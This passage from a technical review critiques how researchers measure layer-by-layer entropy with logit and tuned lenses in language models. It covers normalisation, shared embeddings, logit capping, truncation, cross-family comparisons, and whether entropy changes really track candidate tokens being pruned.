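The entropy of the final distribution, H(p), is the same whichever layer the lens reads. If the equation holds at every layer, average tuned-lens entropy falls whenever the lens's predictions get closer to the final output and rises only when they get further away. Belrose and colleagues report that tuned-lens predictions tend to converge smoothly on the output, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. Average entropy should then fall through nearly all the layers, even in a model whose logit-lens entropy rises over many of them.

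This prediction is conditional. The final normalisation cancels any rescaling of the vector, so the affine map can only adjust the scale of the logits indirectly, by adding or removing a component that softmax ignores. The equation applies to averages over text like the lens's training text, so entropy can still rise for individual tokens, or on average for the unusual text that a model generates from an empty prompt, which Ali and colleagues used to compare model families. A direct test would compute both profiles for the same tokens and count how often ΔH is positive under both lenses.

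At an early layer, the tuned lens's entropy mostly reflects how poorly an affine map can predict the final distribution. If the layer already encodes the model's eventual prediction, but in a form the map can't decode, the lens will still spread probability over many tokens. So even if the rises in entropy disappeared under the tuned lens, that wouldn't make it a better measure of how many candidate tokens remain.

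### Final normalisation and the length of the vector

The final normalisation removes the effect of the residual-stream vector's length, so entropy depends only on the vector's direction. Without normalisation, a layer that lengthens the vector without turning it scales up every logit, which lowers entropy as in the null model. Residual-stream vectors generally grow longer with depth as blocks add to them, so a profile computed without normalisation tends to fall even if the vector's direction stays the same.

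In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately left out the normalisation. They treat the distribution at each layer as an "internal policy" that reinforcement learning can train, and they report that including normalisation made the entropy curves less stable and harder to interpret. This stability is not a reason to trust the unnormalised curves, because vectors that grow steadily from layer to layer would add a smooth downward trend to any entropy profile, and removing that trend could easily make the rest look erratic.

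They also found that their training method worked better without normalisation. Qwen3-8B scored 54.1% without it and 47.8% with it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. This supports omitting it from the readout when training, but a readout can provide a useful training signal whether or not its entropy measures how many tokens are plausible candidates. Without normalisation, even the last point of the profile isn't calculated from the model's real output distribution, so near-zero entropy there doesn't show that the model itself was certain.

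The problem is worse in their measurements of single blocks. To get the entropy change across a feed-forward block, they subtract the entropy of the block's normalised input from the entropy of its raw output. The sign of this change can depend on the output's length alone. If the output pointed in exactly the same direction as the normalised input, entropy would rise if the output was half as long as the input and fall if it was twice as long.

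Normalisation can also distort the entropy when outlier dimensions grow. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of magnitude about 1, and a layer raises two of them to 100. The root mean square goes from 1 to about 2.4, so RMSNorm shrinks all the other entries by that factor. If the two outliers have little effect on the logits, the differences between logits shrink by the same factor. For Gaussian logits with a standard deviation of 3 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the formula ln V − σ²/2 gives a rise in entropy from 6.3 to about 10.1 nats. The effective number of tokens would go from about 560 to 23,000 with no change in their ranking. Checking the root mean square at the layers with the largest rises in entropy would show whether this happens in real models.

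Published formulas do not always show how researchers computed entropy. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) define the logit lens without normalisation, but their appendix states that they applied the final RMSNorm at every layer they measured. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) includes the normalisation in the formula but computes entropy from only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer.

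| Source | Normalisation in the printed formula | Normalisation in the calculation | Tokens included in the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | No | Yes, in their appendix program | Whole vocabulary |
| Tan and colleagues | No | No | Whole vocabulary |
| Meng and colleagues | No | Yes | Whole vocabulary |
| Hu | Yes | Yes | Top 256, rescaled to sum to 1 |

Differences like these matter most when a method depends on absolute entropy values. Meng and colleagues, for example, look for the first measured layer at which entropy is 0.25 nats or less. Using their printed formula could give a different layer for the same token.

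### Shared embeddings

Some models, such as GPT-2, reuse the embedding table as the unembedding, so the logit lens compares the residual stream with the input embeddings. In the first layers, the residual stream may still closely resemble the embedding of the token the model has just read, which gives that token a high score whether or not it is a plausible next token. BLOOM and OPT 125M also share the table, which probably contributed to the lens's tendency to repeat their input, although Belrose and colleagues don't test this explanation.

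Normalising before decoding can reduce entropy from almost the maximum to practically zero. Consider an idealised model with vectors of 2,048 entries, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and embeddings of length 1 that point in random directions. If a token's embedding is decoded before any layer has acted on it, RMSNorm stretches it to a length of about 45. The token's own logit is then about 45 while the others are mostly between −2 and 2, so entropy is practically zero. Without normalisation, the token's own logit is 1, the others are close to 0, and entropy is about 11.76 nats, almost the maximum. Neither figure reflects a prediction of the next token. The effect of normalisation may partly explain why Ali and colleagues report low entropy in the first layers of Llama models while Tan and colleagues report high entropy there.

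When a model uses the same table to embed and unembed tokens, each token's embedding automatically matches its own row of the unembedding. Low entropy at early layers may then only mean that the readout ranks the input token first, which can be checked by comparing the top token with the input token. A model with a separate unembedding, such as Qwen3-8B, doesn't have this automatic match.

### Capped logits

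Google's Gemma 2 models (2024) replace each logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30) before the softmax. This smooth function keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Small logits hardly change (5 becomes 4.95), but large ones move closer together. Logits of 25 and 20 become about 20.5 and 17.5, which reduces the odds between the two tokens from 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1. If these were the only two tokens, entropy would rise from 0.04 to 0.19 nats.

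Gemma 2's soft cap on its final logits preserves the order of the tokens and shrinks every difference between logits, so it can never lower entropy. A lens that applies only the normalisation and the unembedding omits this cap and will tend to underestimate Gemma 2's entropy, especially at layers with large logits. Because the error can vary with depth, it can alter the change in entropy between layers (ΔH) as well as the level of the profile. The last layer gives an easy test, because a readout that includes every step of the model's output stage must reproduce the model's actual probabilities there.

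### Entropy from a truncated token list

Keeping only the top 256 tokens, as Hu does, saves a lot of storage but limits entropy to ln 256, or 5.55 nats. After truncation, uniform distributions over 100,000 tokens and over 1,000 tokens both have this entropy, so a layer that cut the effective number of tokens a hundredfold could appear to leave entropy unchanged.

Truncation can also reverse the sign of ΔH. In the earlier example, where entropy rose while the candidate set shrank from 60 tokens to one, entropy computed over only the top 256 tokens would fall from 4.61 to 0.04 nats. The truncated entropy reflects the change in the candidates better here because it excludes most of the long tail that made the full entropy rise.

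Hu reports that entropy rises and then falls with depth, and takes this as a reproduction of the pattern in *Entropy-Lens*. Both calculations apply the final normalisation, so their agreement gives the pattern some support. Truncation strengthens that support in one respect, because the rise must come from a more even spread among the 256 leading tokens and can't come from probability moving to the thousands below them. But both calculations use the logit lens, so a rise caused by outlier dimensions or by an early match with the input token would appear in both.

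## Entropy profiles measured across model families and training stages

In their broadest comparison, Ali and colleagues computed entropy profiles for 12 language models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters. Each model generated 32 tokens from a blank prompt, and the researchers averaged the profiles of those tokens. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually through the layers. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long, high plateau and fell only near the end.

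Entropy curves from the same family lined up when plotted against depth as a fraction of the total, even when the models had very different numbers of layers. Ali and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters go through the same sequence of expansion and pruning as their larger relatives, but in coarser steps. They support this with plots and with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map, where the models grouped by family rather than size.

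Twelve models in four families is an average of three per family, which is few for a claim about how families behave. Models in a family also share features that affect the readout but have no obvious connection with how a model chooses a token. They usually have the same tokenizer, and so roughly the same vocabulary size and maximum entropy, and they tend to have the same kind of normalisation and similar training data. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the architecture or training produce a given profile.

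Some of the difference between families could also come from the blank prompt, because each model wrote its own text. One may have opened with a greeting while another began a web page, and Ali and colleagues found that profiles vary between poems, scientific pieces and chat logs. Running all 12 models over the same passages would remove this source of variation.

Ali and colleagues also tried the method on transformers that classify images, using 400 pictures from 20 classes. Entropy started high and fell mostly in the final layers, except in the largest model, where it fell earlier and more smoothly. They suggest that behaviour changes abruptly somewhere between 87 and 307 million parameters. But they tested only one model above 87 million, so the difference could be due to something else about that model rather than its size.

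### Recognising families or recognising models

Ali and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to identify a profile's family and, separately, its size class (below 1 billion parameters, 1–3, 3–5 or above 5 billion), using the three closest profiles in the training data. They first stretched all profiles to a common length by linear interpolation because the models have different numbers of layers. They ran the classifier ten times, each time training on a random half of the data and testing on the other half. Macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every class equally and has a maximum of 100, averaged 97.99 for family and 96.31 for size.

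The paper doesn't describe holding out any model, so profiles from the same model were very probably in both the training and test sets of each split. The classifier could then score well just by matching a test profile with training profiles from the same checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights).

The size result makes it more likely that the classifier is recognising individual models. If profiles within a family coincide once depth is rescaled, they should carry little information about size, and the classifier should be much less accurate on size than on family. Yet the two scores are less than two points apart. A classifier that recognises individual models would score similarly on both, because each model has exactly one family and one size. Interpolation may help it tell models apart, since a stretched 12-layer profile has longer straight segments than a stretched 42-layer one.

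A researcher could check whether a family has a recognisable shape by training the classifier on 11 models and testing it on the twelfth. To check the same for model size, it would be better to leave out a whole family at a time. Until someone reports such a test, the scores support only the conclusion that profiles are consistent enough to identify models the classifier was trained on.

### Where Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models narrow

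Tan and colleagues measured profiles on longer text. They had models solve competition mathematics problems from the MATH test set and averaged entropy over all generated tokens. In both Qwen and Llama models, entropy was high in the early layers and close to zero by the last layer. It fell gradually in Qwen models, but only in the last three layers of Llama models, which had 28 or 32 layers. In DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, it fell mostly in the middle layers. Tan and colleagues report that these patterns were stable on other tasks, such as question answering.

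Some of this could come from their readout, which omits the final normalisation, so entropy tends to fall as vectors lengthen with depth. The differences between families might have the same cause, because a model's predictions would appear to narrow gradually if its vectors lengthened steadily, and suddenly if they lengthened suddenly at the end. Plotting vector length next to entropy would show how much of each entropy curve the length explains.

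Tan and colleagues also report the "entropy change" of each attention and feed-forward block, which is the entropy of the block's output minus that of its normalised input. Attention blocks had positive values at all layers in Qwen3 models, but negative values at all layers in the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In Llama models, attention blocks had weakly positive values, as did nearly all the feed-forward blocks, with a negative value only at the final layer.

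The feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, fell into three stages.

| Layers | Entropy change | Interpretation by Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Positive | Expanding exploration |
| 7–26 | Close to zero | Retrieving and integrating stored knowledge |
| 27–36 | Negative | Converging on a prediction |

Tan and colleagues' values compare the residual stream with the vector that a block adds to it, whereas ΔH compares the residual stream at one layer with the residual stream at the layer before. The two are easy to confuse, and they can have opposite signs. Suppose, leaving normalisation aside, that the residual stream in a model with a four-token vocabulary gives logits of (3, 0, 0, 0), which have an entropy of 0.53 nats. A feed-forward block then adds (0.5, 0, 0, 0). Decoded alone, the block's output is nearly uniform, with an entropy of 1.36 nats. Its entropy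 change by Tan and colleagues' measure is therefore +0.83 nats, and the block appears to expand exploration. But the logits now add up to (3.5, 0, 0, 0), which have an entropy of 0.38 nats, so ΔH is −0.15 nats and the block has narrowed the prediction.

The three stages could also arise if feed-forward outputs grow in norm with depth. This growth would move the measure from positive to negative even if every output pointed in the same direction. Values near zero in between would mean only that a block's input and output had similar entropy, which could happen without any retrieval of knowledge.

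Tan and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between each block's output and the residual stream it is added to, which avoids this problem because it depends on the angle between the two vectors, not their lengths. It is positive when the output reinforces the stream, negative when the output partly cancels it, and zero when the two are perpendicular. In Qwen models, feed-forward outputs were roughly perpendicular to the stream in the lower layers, opposed it in the middle layers and reinforced it in the upper ones. This is good evidence that the blocks do different things at different depths.

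Cosine similarity is poor evidence for the names of the stages. Tan and colleagues take reinforcement of the residual stream as a sign of convergence in the upper feed-forward blocks, but when attention in Qwen3 models also reinforces the stream, they take it as consistent with expanded exploration. Cosine similarity evidently doesn't distinguish exploration from convergence, and in their unnormalised readout, adding a vector that points the same way as the stream would normally lower entropy.

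### The disagreement about Llama's first layers

In both studies, entropy in Llama models stays high through most of the layers and falls in the late ones, but the results differ for the first layers.

| | Ali and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models in the paper | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Text | 32 tokens generated from a blank prompt | Solutions to MATH problems |
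| Final normalisation | Applied | Omitted |
| Entropy in the first layers | Low | High |

The models are unlikely to be the cause because the two lists overlap so much. The text could matter, but Tan and colleagues saw little change across tasks, and it would be surprising if mathematical text alone changed the starting entropy from low to high.

Normalisation is the most likely explanation, since it can turn near-maximum entropy into almost none in the first layers of a model that reuses its embedding table as the unembedding. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B reuse the table, but Llama 3 8B has a separate unembedding, so if this explanation is right, the 8B model's entropy should start high even with normalisation. A remark in Ali and colleagues' appendix weakly supports this. They say that entropy starts high and falls late in the image classifiers, much as it does in GPT models and "larger" Llama models.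 This conflicts with the low start that they describe for Llama models in the main text, but it fits a difference between the small models and the 8B one.

This explanation is probably too simple, because GPT-2 also reuses its embedding table, yet GPT models start with high entropy in the same comparison. Perhaps the abrupt change that nostalgebraist noticed in GPT-2's first layer moves the vector further from the input embedding than Llama's first layer does.

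Neither study tests the cause, so it remains unknown. Decoding Llama 3.2 3B on the same text with and without normalisation would take little computing time and show whether normalisation alone can reverse the result.

### Changes during training

Part of an entropy profile's shape comes from pretraining. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) examined Pythia-1B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They fed it averages of several randomly chosen token embeddings instead of ordinary text. With random initial weights, entropy stayed near the maximum at every layer. In the fully trained model, it fell sharply in the last layers, regardless of how many tokens they mixed. Final-layer entropy declined gradually across checkpoints from near the maximum.

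They explain this as a learned tendency to commit to a single token. Some decline in entropy was to be expected, though, because an untrained network has no information about which tokens are likely, and training teaches it to concentrate probability on those that are. The trained model made concentrated predictions even for mixtures unlike anything in its training data, which is a more informative finding.

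Meng and colleagues compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions later trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. On mathematical benchmarks, entropy in the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In the version trained by reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. At layer 10, the effective number of tokens was therefore below about 12 in the base model and above 148 in the other version. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap.

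Tan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training, attributing the patterns mainly to architecture and initial pretraining. They compared Qwen3-4B with its base version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and Llama models with versions given extra pretraining. In all three comparisons, later training changed the patterns only marginally.

Both papers start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B but study different models trained from it. Tan and colleagues' model was trained to imitate written answers, and reinforcement learning might have a larger effect. That doesn't easily explain the results for Qwen3-4B, whose later training included reinforcement learning. The papers also use different readouts, and only Tan and colleagues' curves depend on the length of the residual stream vector. If reinforcement learning changed the vector's direction in the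 middle layers but barely changed how its length grows, their unnormalised curves might hardly change.

The selection of problems may also have widened the gap that Meng and colleagues report. Their full set of plots, for 12 pairs of model and benchmark, includes only problems that the trained model solved and the base model got wrong. They also found that entropy tends to fall later in a base model's correct answers than in its incorrect ones. If the same base model were sampled twice, and only the problems where the first answer was right and the second wrong were kept, the first answers would on average show a later fall even without any training. That tendency is weak within a single model, so selection probably explains only part of a gap as wide as the one in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but we can't tell how much without curves for all problems. Feeding both models the same solutions, including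 wrong ones, would separate the effect of training from the effect of the text.

### "Exploration" and "deliberation"

Tan and colleagues describe high-entropy early layers as exploring the solution space. Meng and colleagues call the longer high-entropy phase in trained models a "deliberation phase". Both descriptions suggest that the model is comparing possible continuations, which is a much stronger claim than saying that a readout gives a wide distribution.

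High entropy alone doesn't show that a layer is exploring or deliberating over continuations. The untrained Pythia-1B had near-maximum entropy at all layers, yet it had no knowledge of any continuation. In a trained model, a layer can have high entropy because it gives weight to several good candidates or because it holds information that the unembedding can't decode, and the entropy profile looks the same in either case. To call a layer exploratory, one would want evidence at least that the tokens it makes more likely are plausible continuations, and that interfering with them changes what the model goes on to write.

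Researchers have also judged similar entropy profiles in opposite ways. Meng and colleagues treat a late fall in entropy as a mark of strong reasoning. Tan and colleagues see the earlier narrowing of predictions in Qwen and DeepSeek-Math as a sign that these models can absorb knowledge well in later training, and contrast it with Llama, where entropy falls latest. Both views can hold, because Meng and colleagues compare a model with its own trained version and Tan and colleagues compare model families. But given these conflicting readings, the depth at which a model's entropy falls does not by itself show how well the model reasons.

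*Do Llamas Work in English?*, a 2024 study by Chris Wendler and colleagues on how multilingual models process text internally, has had some influence on these interpretations. As Meng and colleagues summarise it, the study divided the computation into three phases: processing the input, working in a middle "concept space", and mapping the result to output tokens. Meng and colleagues consider their own curves consistent with this division, but a Llama profile that starts low and rises to a plateau also fits it, as do the three feed-forward stages in Qwen3-4B. The phases are defined by what the layers do, which doesn't predict whether entropy will be high or low, so nearly any profile can be made to fit.

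### Low entropy as evidence about latent reasoning

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used entropy profiles to look for superposition, in which a single vector holds several lines of reasoning at once. Some researchers have proposed that this could happen in latent reasoning, where the model receives a continuous vector at each step instead of a written token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argued that if it did, entropy at intermediate layers should be higher than in ordinary reasoning, where the model writes out its intermediate steps as text.

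The researchers first tested Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training and feeds the model an average of several token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model has just assigned to those tokens. They had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, solve mathematics problems with Soft Thinking and again with ordinary tokens, and computed entropy at five layers after every 50 steps. The two profiles were almost identical, with high entropy in the early and middle layers and near-zero entropy at the last layer. The figure's caption gives 500 problems, but according to an appendix, the curves come from five. The researchers concluded that the mixture collapses to a single interpretation early in the network.

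Entropy profiles are better suited to comparing two conditions in one model than to comparing model families, because both conditions share a readout and many of its errors should cancel. The weakness here is that the "soft" tokens were barely mixed. The weights that QwQ-32B used had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, or an effective number of about 1.2 tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that most soft tokens were therefore ordinary tokens with small weights on others. When they replaced a single soft token with its most probable component, the residual streams in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Such similar inputs were bound to give nearly identical profiles, whether or not the model could use a real mixture.

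They therefore repeated the comparison with equal-weight mixtures of 3, 10 or 15 tokens, which also converged on the single-token state in the middle layers. In QwQ-32B, the entropy profiles with 15 tokens were still indistinguishable from those of ordinary reasoning, which is considerably stronger evidence of collapse.

But their accuracy figures show that equal mixtures did affect the model, even though the measurements at individual steps changed little. On the 500 mathematics problems, QwQ-32B scored 97.08% with ordinary tokens and 93.97% when it mixed three tokens equally, and its solutions became about 25% longer. Small differences at each step may have accumulated over thousands of steps, or the important differences may have occurred between the five layers that the researchers decoded.

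Next-token entropy also doesn't directly measure how much of a mixture remains in the residual stream. Suppose the input is an equal blend of "Paris" and "Rome", and a comma is the likely next token after either. The readout will give the comma nearly all the probability, so entropy will be low even if the residual stream still contains both cities. Low entropy is therefore evidence against superposition over possible next tokens, but much weaker evidence against superposition over cities, plans or partial results that the model isn't about to write.

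Rizvi-Martel and colleagues provide better evidence about models trained to do latent reasoning. They trained models on artificial logic puzzles using Coconut, in which each latent step feeds the model's final hidden state back to it as the next input. In a pretrained GPT-2 that they fine-tuned on the puzzles, entropy at latent steps was low in every layer, while at written reasoning steps it was high in the early layers and had fallen by layer 8 or 9. In a two-layer model trained from scratch, latent steps had higher entropy than written ones.

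Superposition appears to occur in the small model but not in GPT-2, although the GPT-2 result could also come from the readout. A latent input is the final state from the previous step, so it is already in the form that the unembedding decodes best. That alone may well produce a concentrated distribution from the first layer onwards.

An experiment that doesn't involve entropy makes this interpretation convincing. Removing the latent steps left GPT-2's accuracy at 99.0%, so those steps could hardly have been essential, but in the two-layer model it lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

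## Whether entropy changes track candidate tokens being added or dropped

Ali and colleagues connect ΔH to expansion and pruning through the candidate set, the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.6. They claim that the number of candidates grows when entropy rises and shrinks when it falls, and that larger changes in entropy accompany larger changes in the set. They also claim that neighbouring layers share a "non-negligible portion" of their candidates. If both claims hold, a researcher can infer from entropy alone whether a layer added or dropped candidates. A fall in entropy would mean a smaller set, and if most of its members were already candidates one layer earlier, the layer must have dropped some tokens and kept the rest.

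### Entropy and the number of candidates

Ali and colleagues used a Spearman correlation to test whether entropy changes track changes in the number of candidates. This statistic compares the ranking of layers by ΔH with their ranking by change in the number of candidates, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They report 0.825 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.737 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.880 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.854 for Gemma-2-9B. These correlations suggest that in trained models entropy does not typically rise while the candidate set shrinks, although this is possible in principle.

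The true relationship may be even closer, because ΔH measures proportional change, while the change in candidate count is absolute. Going from a uniform distribution over 20,000 tokens to one over 10,000 removes 6,000 candidates, and going from 20 tokens to 10 removes six, but ΔH is −0.693 in both cases. Even if ΔH exactly matched the proportional change in candidate count at every layer, ΔH and the absolute change could still rank the layers differently. Correlating ΔH with the change in the logarithm of the candidate count would avoid this problem.

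However, a Spearman correlation ignores whether the signs agree. If ΔH were −3, −2 and −1 at three layers where the candidate set grew by 10, 20 and 30 tokens, the correlation would be 1, even though entropy fell each time the set grew. The labels "expansion" and "pruning" depend on the signs, so it would be more useful to know how often both quantities move in the same direction. Ali and colleagues show this for one prompt, which asks whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or odd year. Their figure shows ΔH at each layer, with colour marking whether the number of candidates rose or fell.

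They write that "the reported metrics" come from this prompt, but don't make clear whether these include the four correlations. If they do, the correlations may rest on very little data. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so there are only 15 changes between layers at each position. With 15 independent data points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.825 would run from about 0.54 to 0.94, but neighbouring layers are not independent.

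Entropy and set size both measure how concentrated a distribution is, so they should correlate whatever caused the concentration, and more data wouldn't change that. A layer that only scales its logits up or down, without selecting any tokens, would still change both together. The correlations make ΔH a reasonable substitute for counting candidates, but they aren't evidence that the model uses the counted tokens as candidates or eliminates the ones that drop out.

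### Overlap between neighbouring layers

To support their claim about overlap, Ali and colleagues plot the fraction of candidates that each layer shares with the next. They describe this fraction as consistently high, but in the text they give no figures and don't discuss how it varies with depth. They set out to show that layers share a non-negligible portion of their candidates, but reach the stronger conclusion that the candidate sets "remain largely stable". An overlap of 20% could be called non-negligible, but wouldn't make the sets largely stable.

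The fraction of shared tokens also depends on which layer's set it is measured against. If one layer has 1,000 candidates and the next has ten, all of them among the 1,000, the shared tokens make up 100% of the later set and 1% of the earlier one.

Two layers' candidate sets would overlap somewhat by chance, and larger sets would overlap more. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A layer with a nearly uniform distribution would have close to 77,000 candidates, or 60% of the vocabulary. Two random sets of that size would share about 60% of their members, while two random sets of 1,000 would share less than 1%. High overlap on the long, high-entropy plateau of a Llama model would therefore mean much less than the same overlap near the output.

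Neighbouring layers can also share most of their candidates even when nearly all the candidates are replaced over the whole model. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. If each layer kept a random 90% of the previous layer's candidates and no dropped token came back, only about 7% of the first layer's candidates would remain at the last. Comparing layers that are five or ten apart would show whether the same tokens persist.

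Other measurements suggest that the distributions change a great deal from one layer to the next. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) treats the logit-lens output at each layer as a separate language model. Across 50 models, the median KL divergence between adjacent layers was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13. The medians between whole models were lower, at 0.40 for a base model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type, and 2.2 for models of different types.

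This is hard to reconcile with largely stable predictions, but it isn't direct evidence that the candidate sets change. KL divergence also grows when a layer rescales its logits, and it can become very large when one distribution gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the other. Checking whether the candidates change requires looking at the tokens themselves.

### Telling pruning from replacement

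Suppose one layer spreads its probability evenly over four tokens, {a, b, c, d}, which gives an entropy of 1.386 nats. If the next layer spreads it evenly over either {a, b} or {e, f}, entropy falls to 0.693 nats, so ΔH is −0.693. The number of candidates, counted as the fewest tokens whose probabilities total at least 0.6, also falls from three to two in both cases. Only the move to {a, b} is pruning, because the move to {e, f} replaces all the earlier candidates with two new ones.

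High overlap would rule out the move to {e, f}, but some candidates could still have been replaced while others were pruned. To distinguish this from pruning alone, a researcher can count how many candidates stay, enter and leave at each layer. The change in the size of the set is the number entering minus the number leaving, so different movements can produce the same change. Here are three ways to go from 100 candidates to 50.

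| | Stay | Enter | Leave | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning only | 50 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Pruning and replacement | 20 | 30 | 80 | −50 |
| Complete replacement | 0 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

In a flat distribution, thousands of tokens may have nearly the same probability, so a tiny change can move many of them across the 0.6 boundary. The counts would then be large even though the distribution had barely changed. One way to check is to take the smaller of each token's probabilities at the two layers and sum over the vocabulary. The total is 1 if the two layers have identical distributions and 0 if they have no tokens in common. It is 0.5 for the move from {a, b, c, d} to {a, b} and 0 for the move to {e, f}.

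Even a record of "pruning only" doesn't show that a layer evaluated the candidates, because scaling up the logits produces the same record. A layer that only scales up the logits can satisfy both of Ali and colleagues' claims, and they don't report a control for this.

The rescaling baseline for entropy can be adapted to test changes in candidate tokens. All the logits at layer 12 are multiplied by the factor that gives them the same entropy as layer 13, and the resulting candidates are then compared with the actual candidates at layer 13. Any difference in which tokens are favoured must come from something other than scale.

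For example, let the logits of a, b, c and d at layer 12 be (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The entropy is 1.25 nats and the candidates are a and b. Doubling the logits to (3, 2, 1, 0) lowers the entropy to 0.95 nats and leaves only a as a candidate. If layer 13 has these doubled logits, ΔH is −0.30 and the control matches the layer exactly, so there is no selection left to explain. If layer 13 instead has the logits (0, 1, 2, 3), ΔH is still −0.30, but the only candidate is d, the lowest-ranked token at layer 12.

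Changes in scale may still affect the model's behaviour, since some neurons appear to specialise in changing the scale. The control only distinguishes layers that make the existing order more pronounced from layers that change the order.

### Comparing each layer with the final prediction

Researchers more often compare each layer with the model's output than with the previous layer. Suppose the output distribution is uniform over {a, b}. A layer that is uniform over {e, f} has the same entropy as the output but shares no tokens with it. If the layer is instead uniform over {a, b, c, d}, it has twice as many effective tokens as the output but is much closer to it.

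KL divergence captures this difference. Measured from the final distribution to the layer's, it is 0.693 nats for {a, b, c, d} and infinite for {e, f}, although a real softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so in practice it would be very large. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

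The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats (1 bit) when they have no tokens in common. Here it is 0.216 nats for {a, b, c, d} and 0.693 nats for {e, f}.

Both divergences are sensitive to the scale of the logits, but the rank of the model's eventual top token, which nostalgebraist plotted, is not. Settling depth, the layer after which the top token no longer changes, is a related measure. Rank and settling depth each track only one token, so they can't show what happens to the other candidates.

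| Measure | Separates pruning from replacement? | Changes when a layer only rescales its logits? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy change (ΔH) | No | Yes |
| Change in number of candidates | No | Usually |
| Candidates staying, entering and leaving | Yes | Usually, but tokens never enter and leave together |
| Divergence from the final distribution | Only partly | Yes |
| Rank of the eventual top token | Only for that token | No |
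| Settling depth of the top token | Only for that token | No |

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems. From around the middle of the model, the KL divergence from the final distribution dropped, and each layer's five most probable tokens overlapped more and more with those of the output. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of the model as refining the prediction.

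The overlap result suggests that this refinement includes replacing some candidate tokens. Rescaling the logits can't change which five tokens rank highest, so a sharp rise in the overlap means that tokens from the final top five displaced others. The logit lens may exaggerate the effect, because earlier layers could already have represented the final tokens in a form it can't decode.

### Early guesses and how often they change

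In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to track how the top-ranked token changed across layers in four models. They cut off English Wikipedia passages at random points, had each model predict the next token, and sorted each layer's top token by how common it is in Wikipedia.

At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, the final prediction differed from the first layer's top token in about 80% of cases where that token was one of the ten most common, and in nearly all cases where it was outside the 100 most common.

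Gupta and colleagues interpret the common tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered enough context and later refines. This is plausible, but the common tokens may instead come from the lens. The lens is trained to match the final distribution, so when it can't decode an early state, it minimizes its loss by outputting the average final distribution, which common tokens dominate.

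Two tests checked the tuned lens for bias. In the first, the average probability that the lens gave each token at early layers was close to the token's average probability at the output, so the lens wasn't inflating common tokens overall. But a lens that ignored the hidden state and always output the average would also pass this test. In the second, the lens was retrained after the influence of "the" on the training objective was cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction at early layers. This makes it unlikely that the preference for "the" simply reflects how often the word appeared in the lens's training, but it doesn't show that the model itself had produced "the" as a candidate.

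Gupta and colleagues got the opposite result with the logit lens, where rare tokens made up most of the top predictions at early layers. They attribute this to the lens's failure to decode those layers. Whether early predictions appear to favor common or rare tokens therefore depends on the readout.

Their figures also suggest that new candidates can enter while entropy falls. The 1,000 most common tokens make up about 60–65% of the text, so a lens that output plain token frequencies would have a candidate set of just under 1,000 tokens. But the model's final prediction was outside the 1,000 most common tokens in roughly 40% of cases. If the early output for each passage is close to plain frequencies, those predicted tokens must have become candidates in later layers. Average tuned-lens entropy should still be falling through most of these layers, so anyone judging by ΔH alone would call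 this pruning.

On multiple-choice questions, a model may change its answer while its candidates stay the same. Gupta and colleagues found that the four option letters, A to D, reached the top ranks by about the middle of the model, after which the top prediction kept switching between them. If two letters swap probabilities and all other probabilities stay the same, neither the entropy nor the candidate set changes.

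They confirmed the two phases with activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another. They took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose options were "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The ranks also suggest that the model narrows its options to the right kind of answer partway through, but this result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a lens.

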